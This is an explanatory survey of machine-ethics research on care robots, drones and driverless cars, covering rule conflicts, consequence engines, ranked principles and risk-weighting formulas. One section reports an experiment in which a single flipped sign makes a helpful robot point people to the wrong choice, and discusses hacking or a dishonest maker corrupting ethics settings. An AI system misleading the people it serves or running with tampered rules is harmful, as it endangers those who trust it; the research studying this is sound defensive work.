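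A SLEEC rule requires a response when something happens, unless a stated condition calls for a different response or none. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) show how two such rules can conflict in a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The other requires it to call within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, but forbids it to call during those four minutes if the user does not agree.

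Software that compares rules in pairs can detect that these two conflict. If the smoke alarm sounds just after the user has refused help, one rule requires a call that the other forbids. Shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict, because the ban then always ends before the alarm's two-minute deadline.

Another program checks whether the rules as a whole still let the robot do its job, and it can find a worse fault. If a rule forbids calling for help without the user's agreement, the robot would never call for someone who had fallen and passed out, because an unconscious person cannot agree to anything. Calinescu and colleagues therefore limit the ban to cases where the user is responsive and does not agree. The robot then needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anyone answers.

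Even the corrected rule can fail someone. A woman who has hit her head might answer the robot and refuse help without understanding how badly she is hurt, and a cognitive impairment makes this more likely. The rule treats her refusal as an autonomous choice. Checking for conflicts would not reveal the mistake, because the rules are consistent and the robot can obey them, so someone has to think of the case.

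The same researchers use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program or model satisfies a stated property in every case the model covers. In one design they describe, the robot finishes its current task before it turns to an emergency. The verification software produced a sequence of events in which the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal and called for help more than four minutes after the fall. Calinescu and colleagues consider cancelling the robot a good outcome if developers cannot remove such faults.

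A proof about a model does not guarantee that the finished robot will follow the rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes a subsystem that overrides a rehabilitation robot's plans when one of nine SLEEC rules applies. In 750 simulated cases with random conditions, the subsystem chose the required action every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. A car at 60 miles per hour travels about 7 feet in 76 milliseconds, so checking rules this way could be fast enough even for a crash, provided the car has already recognised what is happening. The rule-checking software's running time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but a set of 40 short rules took only about 15 milliseconds.

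The perfect score shows that the subsystem follows its rules. It doesn't measure whether the rules are good, because the researchers used the same rules to work out the correct answers. They demonstrated only one rule on the real humanoid robot, without its time limits.

That rule applies when a patient stops exercising during a training session. Normally the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it offers encouragement. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks the patient how to proceed, and if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. The designers chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, but as coded, the software considers each exception only when the one before it applies. It would therefore show the next exercise to a patient who finished every repetition and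 then felt chest pain. The designers acknowledge that severe physical problems belong in the robot's ordinary programming, outside the ethics module, which handles courtesy, privacy and diet.

### Rules with degrees

Some conditions are hard to treat as either true or false. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, a nursing-home resident asks a robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them if she is dressed. If she is undressed, it should keep them closed to protect her privacy, unless she is highly distressed.

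To estimate her distress, the robot works out how well her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature fit categories such as "old" or "high". Each combination of categories has a distress value *D* of 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium or 0.8 for high. The weight *w* of a combination is the weakest of its four fits. The score is the weighted average, Σ*Dw* / Σ*w*. In the example it comes to 0.635, above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains.

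The outcome depends heavily on that threshold. If only medium and high combinations apply, a score of 0.635 means that the medium ones carry 55% of the weight. With the threshold at 0.65, halfway between medium and high, the robot would have kept the curtains closed. Fuzzy logic lets the robot record degrees of distress, but it must still either open the curtains or leave them closed, so someone has to set the threshold. The measurements may also mislead the robot, since a fever can raise a person's heart rate and temperature without any distress. Assadi and Inverardi offer only a worked example, with no trial on a robot or in simulation.

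### Learning which reasons come first

People wrote all of the rules above in advance, but a machine could instead learn its rules from corrections. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose a governor that does this in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. A moral module works out which kinds of action are permissible, an ordinary AI system chooses among them, and a guard blocks any other action.

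In one example, a patient writes to a therapy chatbot that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The chatbot does nothing because it has a rule to protect private information, including his location. A human overseer objects that it should have reported the danger, and the moral module adds a rule to report foreseeable harm, which outranks the privacy rule.

Suppose the patient also asks the chatbot not to intervene. The chatbot has a rule to respect patients' wishes, and nothing ranks that rule against the duty to report. The moral module therefore permits either course, and the ordinary AI system chooses between them. It may consider its own goals, the real risk to the patient or the chance that intervening would work. Jahn and colleagues designed the governor to keep moral reasoning separate and open to inspection, but in this case it leaves the most difficult choice to the part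 of the system that is hardest to inspect. An overseer could add the missing ranking afterwards, but that might be too late for this patient. The researchers worked through the case on paper. Small trial versions of the system exist, and the full version is still in development.

Other researchers work with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines the task as finding the strategy that best accomplishes a mission among those that satisfy the rules, but sets aside cases in which the rules conflict. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, tested such a conflict. In her simulation, an agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge. It can knock people off the bridge, and people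 elsewhere sometimes fall into the water, where they will drown unless the agent pulls them out. From a simulated judge's feedback, the agent learned that it must not push people, that it must rescue those in the water, and that rescue takes priority when the two duties conflict.

In 1,000 runs, someone ended up in the water 631 times, and the agent rescued them every time. It also pushed someone off the bridge in 44 runs, the same number of runs in which its two duties conflicted. Dargasz compared it with an agent that had no explicit duties, only a single reward that combined deliveries, rescues and a penalty for pushing. That agent made 874 rescues and pushed nobody.

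Some of this difference comes from the artificial setting. The comparison agent had learned where a person would fall in and waited there, while the rule-following agent often finished its delivery before anyone fell. The 44 pushes are a more serious objection to the rules. The comparison agent had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. The rule-following agent had learned only that rescue outranks not pushing, so it hurried across even when a short wait would have satisfied both duties.

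Dargasz defends the ranking by arguing that the judge did not know how long a person could stay afloat or how likely a collision was to push someone in. She then made both drowning and being pushed in matters of chance, and started every run with the two duties in conflict. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step and a 50% chance that a collision would push someone in, the agent completed 761 rescues in 1,000 runs and pushed someone 456 times. When she raised the chance of drowning to 30%, it completed only 413 rescues and pushed someone 450 times. The agent kept the same ranking throughout because the ranking ignores probabilities. Dargasz accepts that in a real emergency, visible signs such as frantic movements should inform the judge's ranking, but leaves open how much they should change it. She tested the agent only in simulation.

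### A governor trained on written descriptions

The designers of *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* replace written prohibitions with a learned estimate of risk. They trained a small language model on sentences about acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The model reads a description of a robot arm's next task, and the governor calculates a risk score:

*R* = 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *m*) + 0.2*V*

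Here *p* is the probability that the task is unacceptable, *m* is the model's confidence in the more probable label, and *V* is the variance of the two labels' probabilities. If the score reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task. The last two terms partly cancel out, because the term with *m* adds risk when confidence is low, but with only two labels, *V* is largest when confidence is highest.

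The model classified about 73% of the test sentences correctly. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, almost a third, and wrongly flagged 324 acceptable ones. These results don't fit the designers' description of the governor as a conservative safety filter, which should produce more false alarms than misses. As training continued, the model got worse on new sentences while it improved on those it had already seen, a sign that it was memorising examples.

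The researchers tested the governor on descriptions of simulated tasks, without a camera or a real arm, and they rely on other parts of the controller to detect physical hazards. The description "hand the patient a cup", for example, does not indicate whether the coffee is scalding. Overriding the task also requires a safe position for the arm to move to. An arm working at a bench usually has one, but an arm holding up a patient could injure her by letting go.

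## Choosing when every option does harm

An ethics module that can only forbid actions needs a harmless action to fall back on. Arkin's ethical governor has one, because a drone that holds its fire can carry on with its mission. An uncrewed aircraft that is running out of fuel may have no harmless option. If its rules forbid it to endanger people, damage property or wreck itself, and landing at any site within reach would break at least one of them, the module rejects every site and the aircraft comes down wherever it runs out of fuel.

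When prohibitions rule out every action, including doing nothing, the module needs some other way to choose. One option is to predict how much harm each action would do and pick the least harmful. Another is to rank moral principles by seriousness and pick the action that breaks the least serious ones.

### Predicting who gets hurt

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot can sense the hole, but the person has not seen it. The robot's consequence engine simulates each move the robot could make, along with the person's likely path. It then scores the danger to each of them from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, with 4 for a low-speed collision. With four possible moves, the scores might be:

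| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, but person falls into hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, but person falls into hole |

The robot chooses by a short rule. If the person is equally safe whatever it does, it takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and collides with her before she reaches the hole. An absolute ban on colliding with people would have ruled out the only action that helps.

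The rule also covers cases where the robot can't stop the person from falling into the hole. All her scores are then 10, and the robot keeps itself out.

In his 2025 talk, Winfield added that moving ahead right has the lowest combined score, 8 against 10 or 20. In this table, adding the two scores leads to the same choice as looking only at the person's score, but in other cases the choices can differ. Suppose the robot could divert the person only by falling in itself, with a score of 10 for the robot and 4 for the person. The original rule would still choose the rescue. Adding the scores would give 14 for the rescue and 10 for standing still, so the robot would let her fall. An instruction to choose the least harm is therefore incomplete until someone decides whose harm counts and by how much.

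### Trials with one and two people in danger

Winfield, Blum and Liu tested the idea with small wheeled robots in an arena measuring 220 by 180 centimetres. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square. Robot A had the consequence engine, and robot H stood in for the person. H drove straight ahead and could not detect the hole, but it steered away from anything that came too close. An overhead system tracked the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulations.

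The engine reassessed the possible actions every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement in that interval. Winfield and colleagues simulated each action for 10 seconds, which left room for about 30 actions. Each action was a destination on a grid of 30 points around the hole and A's goal. Instead of the 0-to-10 scores, the real robots used a formula that favoured points near A's goal. When the simulation predicted danger to H, a stronger formula favoured points near H.

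When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route, intercepted H and then carried on to its goal. It rescued H in every run. In one run, A predicted the danger about 4 seconds after the start, reached H at 5.6 seconds and arrived at its goal at 14.8 seconds.

The perfect record depends partly on H's collision avoidance, which made H turn away when A drove close. A woman looking at her phone might step around the robot and walk on into the hole. A was also programmed with the hole's position and with the assumption that H would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed, which was nearly true. The trials still show that a robot with accurate information about its surroundings can predict and prevent a simple accident in real time.

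The third set of trials added another stand-in, H2. Both stand-ins started the same distance from the hole and drove towards it. In 33 runs, A rescued one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield explains that A had enough time to rescue one stand-in even in the runs where it rescued neither. The videos showed A "dithering". It set off towards one stand-in, turned towards the other almost at once, and lost too much time to reach either.

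The dithering happened because the engine kept no memory of its previous decision. With only one stand-in, starting afresh helped by correcting errors in the prediction as A got closer. With two in almost equal danger, a tiny change in position could reverse the choice half a second later. The successful runs depended heavily on luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one stand-in first, and A reached it before the other could divert it.

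Winfield and colleagues could have programmed a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they decided that such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That seems too cautious as a reason not to fix the robot's dithering. A robot that picked one stand-in at random and stuck to its choice would probably have rescued someone in most of the 14 failed runs. It would also have given each stand-in the same chance, without having to judge whose life matters more.

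A rule that used more information would raise harder questions. It might send the robot to the nearest person, to the one it is most likely to save, or to a child before an adult. It would also have to specify when the robot may abandon a rescue it has begun. Suppose going straight to one person gives a 90% chance of saving her and no chance of saving the other, while a different route gives a 50% chance of saving both and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second route saves more people on average (1 rather than 0.9), but it is five times as likely to end with two deaths.

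The choice of scores can also settle moral questions without anyone noticing. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine so that it could add up the danger to everyone in a group and minimise the number of people harmed. If a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, colliding with three people would score 12 and letting one person fall would score 10, so the robot would let that person fall to spare the other three a low-speed bump. A designer could prevent this by making a fall score 1,000, but would then have decided that no realistic number of bumps outweighs a death. Most people would agree, though many would hesitate if the collisions broke people's legs.

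In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield reports that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper told him such a robot's ethics are consequentialist and that it is "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration". She thinks any plausible moral theory must give some weight to consequences, even if other things matter too. Winfield adds that starting with consequences is practical because a robot can estimate them by simulation.

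Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that simulation works for predicting collisions but not for establishing risks to a person's free will. This limitation matters more when a patient refuses treatment than when someone is about to fall into a hole. For practical reasons, a later version of the engine, used on humanoid robots, evaluated only a limited selection of actions, so it could miss a good one that the rest of the controller had not supplied.

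### Ranking the principles

The example of the aircraft running out of fuel comes from *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues. They wrote software for a simulated uncrewed aircraft that normally follows plans designed to comply with the rules of the air. When no plan applies, or the available ones have failed, the software gets new ones from a planner. The planner labels each new plan with the principles it risks breaking, and the software picks the least unethical plan. Dennis and colleagues call the principles "soft constraints" because the aircraft may break one if every alternative is at least as bad.

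Their general ranking puts harm to people first, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. For each phase of flight, they turn the ranking into more specific principles and number them, with higher numbers for more serious breaches. The emergency landing has three possible sites in the original scenario, and Dennis and Fisher include an empty field as a fourth in their later account:

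| Landing site | Principles at risk, with seriousness |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |
| Field with overhead power lines | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), collision with objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), damage to own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | Collision with people (5), low-flying rule (2) |

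The aircraft lands in the empty field if it can. If not, the software compares the other sites, starting with the most serious principle. Only the field with people risks a breach at level 5, so it ranks last. The road and the field with power lines each risk one breach at level 4, so they tie. At level 3, the field with power lines risks a breach and the road does not, so the aircraft lands on the road.

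The numbers show only the order of the principles, so adding them up would be a mistake. The field with people totals 7 and the field with power lines totals 10, so if the road were unavailable, choosing the lowest total would land the aircraft among the people. Comparing the most serious breaches first prevents this, because no amount of property damage can then outweigh a risk to a person.

The drawback of that protection for people is that Dennis and colleagues record whether a plan risks breaking a principle, but not how badly or how likely it is to do so. A field with one walker at its far edge gets the same label as a field hosting a school sports day, so the software ranks them equally. It would also bring down a power line that supplies a hospital rather than take a tiny risk of hitting the walker. Estimates of probability and severity, like those in risk formulas for cars, would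 help with both problems.

The scenario also omits the difficulty of finding out what is on the ground. Instead of a real planner, Dennis and colleagues used lists of plans written for each scenario, with the labels already attached. A real aircraft would have to determine from the air that the road was empty and would still be empty when it landed.

### NASA's Moral Compass

NASA engineers have brought a similar ranking closer to use. Their software, which builds on the F-16's ground-collision system, includes a component called the Moral Compass. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, the software puts human safety first, then preventing property damage, then completing the mission. It is mainly for aircraft with no pilot on board, and it may let one be damaged or destroyed to avoid an aircraft with people in it.

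Mark Skoog, who led the work at NASA, explains the mechanism in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). Separate programs, called monitors, each watch for one danger, such as the ground or other aircraft. Each monitor works out how bad the consequences would be if it did not get control, and the Moral Compass gives control to the monitor that predicts the worst outcome. For example, it chooses between the ground monitor and the traffic monitor when one would turn the aircraft away from rocks and the other would turn it away from another aircraft.

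The Moral Compass compares the harm of leaving each danger unattended, whereas the software by Dennis and colleagues compares the harm that each plan could cause. The difference matters when avoiding the rocks means hitting the other aircraft. The monitor's calculation would have to include the people on that aircraft. Otherwise, the safest response to one danger could create a worse one.

NASA reports that in simulator tests, the software avoided mid-air collisions at a rate far above the standards under consideration for small uncrewed aircraft. Its forced-landing system was at least as safe as a human pilot operating within sight of the aircraft in rural and wilderness areas. An aircraft is most likely to find an empty field in those areas, so the result is little evidence of how the system would handle an engine failure over a town. The pandemic prevented the team from completing its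 flight tests.

### What model checking proved

Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues chose designs they could check mathematically. They used model checking, a form of formal verification in which a program explores every course of events a model allows and tests whether a stated property always holds.

For the emergency landing, Dennis and Fisher checked the software's choice for every combination of the four sites. It always followed the ranking, landing on the road only when no empty field was available.

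In their original work, Dennis and colleagues proved a more general property in a different emergency. An intruder aircraft approaches head-on, and the rules of the air require the uncrewed aircraft to turn right. If the intruder keeps coming, the planner offers a left turn, an emergency landing and a return to base. The left turn breaks the rule, and the other two carry more serious risks. In the model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any time. The researchers proved that whenever the aircraft chose a plan that broke a principle, every plan it had not yet tried broke one at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states. The model was very small, and they left open how well the method would scale.

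For the rebuilt consequence engine, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* replaces the arena with a grid of 25 squares, with the hole in the centre. The robot can move to any square in one step. Two simulated people each have a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

Model checking proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that people never fell into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and the person who needed help. It did prove that a person never fell in if the robot had a safe path to them and detected that they were in danger.

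Dennis and colleagues had not expected this to hold for both people, since the robot would have to abandon one of them if both moved towards the hole at the same time. But whenever that happened in the model, the hole blocked the robot's path to the second person. The proof therefore did not cover the dilemma that caused the dithering in 2014.

In a further calculation, the first person never fell in, while the second fell in about 72% of the time. The difference came from the robot's first move, which involved no moral reasoning. Before anyone was in danger, the robot went to the corner nearest its goal, which put the hole between it and the second person. The engine looked only one action ahead, so it could not take into account that this harmless move would leave the robot unable to help.

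This result supports an objection to the whole approach. In the aviation magazine Flying, Luuk van Dijk, who founded a company that develops flight-control systems, argues that nobody should build an aircraft that must decide whom to kill at each landing. He thinks designers can prepare for such situations in advance, and adds that even human pilots rarely make a balanced choice between two bad options. An aircraft that always stays within gliding distance of an empty field will seldom need a ranking of worse places to land. Such planning should come first and would probably save more people than a better ranking. It cannot cover every case, though, because a fault can shorten the gliding distance or people can walk onto the field. An aircraft without a ranking would then have no basis for avoiding people on the ground.

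To test the engine's choices separately from the grid, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield gave it four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the person in the hole, the robot in the hole, the person in a collision, or the robot in a collision. Model checking covered all the combinations and proved that the engine chose an action that put the person in the hole only when every other action did too. The engine therefore follows its priorities correctly, but the proof does not show whether those priorities are good.

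*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* acknowledges that these priorities are too simple. The engine always puts people before robots, so it would destroy the robot rather than let it move slightly too close to someone. A robot that is alone with one person may be expendable, but if it is holding up a collapsed wall or carrying medicine for a whole ward, destroying it could kill people the simulation does not include.

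### Changing one line

A machine that can work out how to help someone can also work out how to harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this with two humanoid robots in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. They modelled the experiment on a shell game, in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball. One robot stood in for the player and had to move onto one of two buttons without information about which was correct. The other robot, its assistant, had that information.

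About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. It predicted where the player was going from the direction of movement, and assumed that the player would go wherever it pointed. It then scored where each of them would end up:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Here exp is the exponential function and *d* is the distance in metres from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button, exactly 0.5 at 25 centimetres and almost 1 at a metre. The assistant took the action with the highest value if the highest and lowest values differed by more than 0.2.

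The value depended on the two scores, *h* for the human player and *r* for the robot assistant. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that combined them:

| Assistant | Value of an action | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *h* | Pointed to the correct button if the player was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise did nothing |
| Competitive | *r* | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the player did |
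| Aggressive | −*h* | Pointed to the wrong button if the player was heading for the correct one, and otherwise did nothing |

A single minus sign turned the helpful assistant into one that made the player lose. The aggressive version gained nothing from the player's loss and never went to the correct button itself.

The stand-in player always trusted the assistant. A person would probably stop listening after losing twice. But people in an emergency may not have time to learn that a machine is misleading them. A driver who gets only one warning, a second before a crash, will probably follow it.

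Unsurprisingly, a program that finds the best outcome for someone can also find the worst. The experiment is more useful for showing how little an attacker would need to change, since the predictions, the knowledge of the game and the movements all stayed the same.

An error could have the same effect as an attack. In one scenario in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an uncrewed aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. In the text, damage to the uncrewed aircraft has a seriousness of 1 and a collision with a crewed aircraft has a seriousness of 4, so the uncrewed aircraft turns left into runway lights. The code printed in the paper reverses these numbers. This is presumably a misprint, since the paper reports the left turn, but software using the printed numbers would steer the uncrewed aircraft straight into the crewed one.

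Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineers alone cannot prevent the misuse of ethical robots, and that governments need to provide rules backed by law. Without such rules, they argue, work on ethical robots will increase the risk of misuse.

### Whether the risk of tampering outweighs the benefit

Until 2014, Winfield thought ethical robots were impossible, and then he helped to build one. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he writes that two years earlier he had believed the benefits outweighed the risks, but "now I'm not so sure". He had come to doubt that it was wise to put ethical decision-making into machines such as driverless cars. He still had these doubts in 2025, when he gave a talk with "why we probably shouldn't" in its title.

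Winfield describes three ways in which someone could corrupt a robot's ethics. A dishonest manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits customers, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests. He sees no technical remedy for this, though standards and the fear of exposure would help. A user or technician could choose harmful settings, by accident or on purpose, and the best protection is to have no adjustable settings. Hacking worries him most, because one attack on the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars could turn them into weapons.

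The software in The Moral Compass, by contrast, does not fix how much weight each consequence gets, so a regulator or other authority can supply its own rules. Aviation Week praises this flexibility because an aircraft could adopt local rules on noise and privacy when it flies from open country over a city. But any mechanism for loading new rules can also load bad ones. A sensible compromise would be to let local authorities change the rules on noise while keeping the priority of human life fixed.

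Encryption would make hacking harder. A robot could also check its ethical rules against a secure server, but designers must then decide what happens if the check fails. Vanderelst and Winfield suggested in 2016 that the robot should shut down. Shutting down is reasonable for a robot assisting in a shell game but dangerous for a car on a motorway. In 2018, Winfield suggested that the robot should switch off its explicit ethics and keep running, which is safer for a car if it still has ordinary brakes and fixed rules. Neither encryption nor the server check would stop an attacker who had stolen the keys.

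Critics of this argument can object that hackers do not need an ethics module to do harm. Someone who controls the steering of an ordinary driverless car can already drive it into a crowd, and a car with automatic braking already detects pedestrians. Winfield agrees that these cars are vulnerable, but thinks they are much harder to turn into weapons. With an ethics module, a few rules govern the machine's behaviour, so an attacker can change those rules and the rest of the controller will carry out the harm.

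An ethics module with only a few rules is also easier to protect. After every update, engineers can inspect a single line of code and could repeat the proof that the engine never puts a person in the hole if another action would avoid it. The minus sign would make that proof fail. These checks would catch mistakes and some attacks, but they wouldn't stop an attacker who could also falsify them, or a manufacturer who wanted the harmful behaviour.

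Winfield's argument is strongest where an ethics module would add little. If a car with good brakes and a few fixed rules would almost never face a choice between harms, even a small risk of a fleet-wide attack could outweigh the lives the module saved. The argument is weaker for an uncrewed aircraft that regularly flies over towns, because it needs some ranking of landing sites in case its engine fails. The aircraft's designers could still make the ranking short, fix it before take-off and prevent anyone from changing it by radio.

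## Dividing risk among people on the road

The emergency-landing software by Dennis and colleagues records only whether a plan could hurt someone. That would be useless in a car, since almost any movement in traffic could hurt someone. A car's controller also has to account for how likely and how severe the harm would be.

*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes a driverless car with a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving left puts the car's passengers in more danger because the truck is so heavy, while moving right puts the cyclist in more danger. The car will probably hit neither, but its position in the lane still divides a small risk between its passengers and the cyclist. Choosing that position means deciding how much risk each person should bear, rather than who should die, as in the trolley problem.

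### Why critics reject trolley cases

Basl and Behrends observe in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that crash scenarios and the use of trolley cases to resolve them have dominated discussion of driverless cars. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, thinks such cases are a poor basis for regulation (*Enter Technico*, 2025). In a trolley case, everyone knows who will die on each track. But a car that swerves might roll over or hit someone it had not detected, and the people it hits might die or escape with bruises. Trolley cases don't help a programmer compare a small chance of death with a large chance of a broken leg.

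In the trolley problem, the trolley follows a set track if nobody acts. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger et al., 2021) points out that a self-driving car has no such default, because its software actively calculates every path, including the one straight ahead. This makes it harder to say that the car merely let someone die.

Hölzer would have the car brake by default. He cites UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping systems. It lets a car swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking, causes no collision with another road user in the car's predicted path, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. This is a sensible rule for the last second before a crash, but it does not determine how much room a car should give a cyclist on an ordinary road. Hölzer also warns that a fall in crashes can hide a shift of risk from people in cars to people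 outside them.

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose book on driverless cars Hölzer reviews, defend trolley cases on the grounds that these isolate the moral question. Hölzer replies that they later tell legislators in the same book that probabilities matter. The defence is still partly right, because if a crash is certain, each person's risk is the harm they will suffer, so a formula for dividing small risks also selects whom to hit. The European Commission's expert group on driverless cars accordingly treats dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management.

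### How the planner chooses a path

A planner is the part of a car's controller that picks its path and speed. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, present one that divides risk deliberately. It repeats four steps throughout a journey:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path creates for each road user.
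2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, using checks such as whether the car can physically follow the path and whether the risk stays below a limit, the maximum acceptable risk. It keeps only the paths at the highest level available.
3. It calculates a cost for each remaining path.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost for one time step, then starts again.

A road user's risk is *R* = *pH*, where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the estimated harm, from 0 for none to 1 for the greatest possible. A neural network predicts where the other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is, which gives *p*. The researchers fitted a formula for *H* to American crash records:

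*H* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*₂))

Here Δ*v* is the change in the road user's speed during the crash, *c*₂ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact, and all three constants come from the data. The lighter road user's speed changes more. If a 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres per hour hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 47 kilometres per hour and the car's by about 3. Pedestrians and cyclists have a separate version of the formula because they have no vehicle around them.

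The risk changes along a path, so the planner uses the highest value. The limit on this risk is above zero because a car allowed no risk could never move. The car stays behind cyclists if overtaking them would exceed the limit and staying behind would not. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner compares paths by risk alone. Below the limit, comfort and progress also count, so a faster journey can outweigh a small extra risk to a cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues compare the limit to a speed limit, which also trades safety against mobility, and leave the value of the risk limit to public debate.

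Four principles determine the cost of risk:

- Total risk is *T* = Σ*Rᵢ* / *n*, the average risk of the *n* road users. The path with the lowest average also has the lowest sum.
- Equality is *E* = Σ|*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*| / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2), the average difference in risk between any two road users.
- The worst-off principle, from the philosopher John Rawls, is *W* = (max *Hᵢ*)^*γ*. It considers only the greatest harm that anyone could suffer. The exponent *γ* is at least 1 and makes the cost smaller, because *W* leaves out the usually low probabilities.
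- Responsibility is *F* = Σ*rᵢRᵢ*, where *rᵢ* is a road user's share of the blame for the danger, from 0 to just under 1.

With *a*, *b* and *c* as the weights of the first three principles, the cost is:

risk cost = *aT* + *bE* + *cW* − (*a*/*n*)*F*

The preprint misprints this formula by repeating the total-risk cost in the last term, which would cancel the first term. The text makes clear that the responsibility cost belongs there. In his thesis, Geisslinger also adds the division by *n* and warns that a car might otherwise try to increase the risk of someone at fault. With ten road users, the average includes a tenth of each person's risk. Without the division, any *r* above 0.1 would outweigh that tenth, and the first and last terms together would reward the car for endangering the person at fault.

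Geisslinger combines several principles because each can give very bad results on its own. Under the equality principle, the certainty of the greatest possible harm to two people would be preferable to a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them. Under the worst-off principle, a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.9 is worse than a 10% chance of a harm of 0.8.

### A cyclist, a passenger and a truck

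Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist while a truck approaches in the other lane. Path A leaves the cyclist little room. Path B leaves more, but brings the car closer to the truck. These invented figures describe a near miss:

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 5% × 0.6 = 0.030 | 3% × 0.6 = 0.018 |
| Passenger's risk | 2% × 0.1 = 0.002 | 6% × 0.3 = 0.018 |
| Total-risk cost *T* | 0.016 | 0.018 |
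| Equality cost *E* | 0.028 | 0 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Path A has the lower total risk, path B spreads risk more equally, and the two tie on the worst-off principle. If nobody is at fault and the paths are equally fast and comfortable, A scores 0.016*a* + 0.028*b* and B scores 0.018*a*, where lower is better. The planner therefore chooses B when *b* is more than about 7% of *a*. Below that threshold, it chooses A and gives the cyclist 15 times the passenger's risk. If the maximum acceptable risk for any road user were 0.02, however, path A would be invalid whatever the weights.

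Giving equality a large weight causes a different problem. Suppose the car also has a path C, on which the cyclist's risk is 0.018 and the passenger's is 0.002. C is safer than B for the passenger and no worse for the cyclist. But if *a* and *b* are equal, C has a cost of 0.026*a* and B has a cost of 0.018*a*, so the planner would choose B and put the passenger at greater risk for nobody's benefit. Philosophers call this levelling down. The formula can favour levelling down whenever *b* is more than half of *a*, however many road users there are. In this example, setting *b* between 7% and 50% of *a* would protect the cyclist without levelling down.

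### Who may set the weights

According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), it is currently mainly the car's designers who decide how to divide risk. Designers have a commercial reason to favour the passenger, because the passenger is the customer. Geisslinger and colleagues cite research in which people had a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect their passengers whatever the harm to others. The same researchers want the weights to come from a social consensus, but they also suggest that individual users might choose their own. The second suggestion is hard to defend, because a passenger who lowered the equality weight would increase the risk to a cyclist who had no say.

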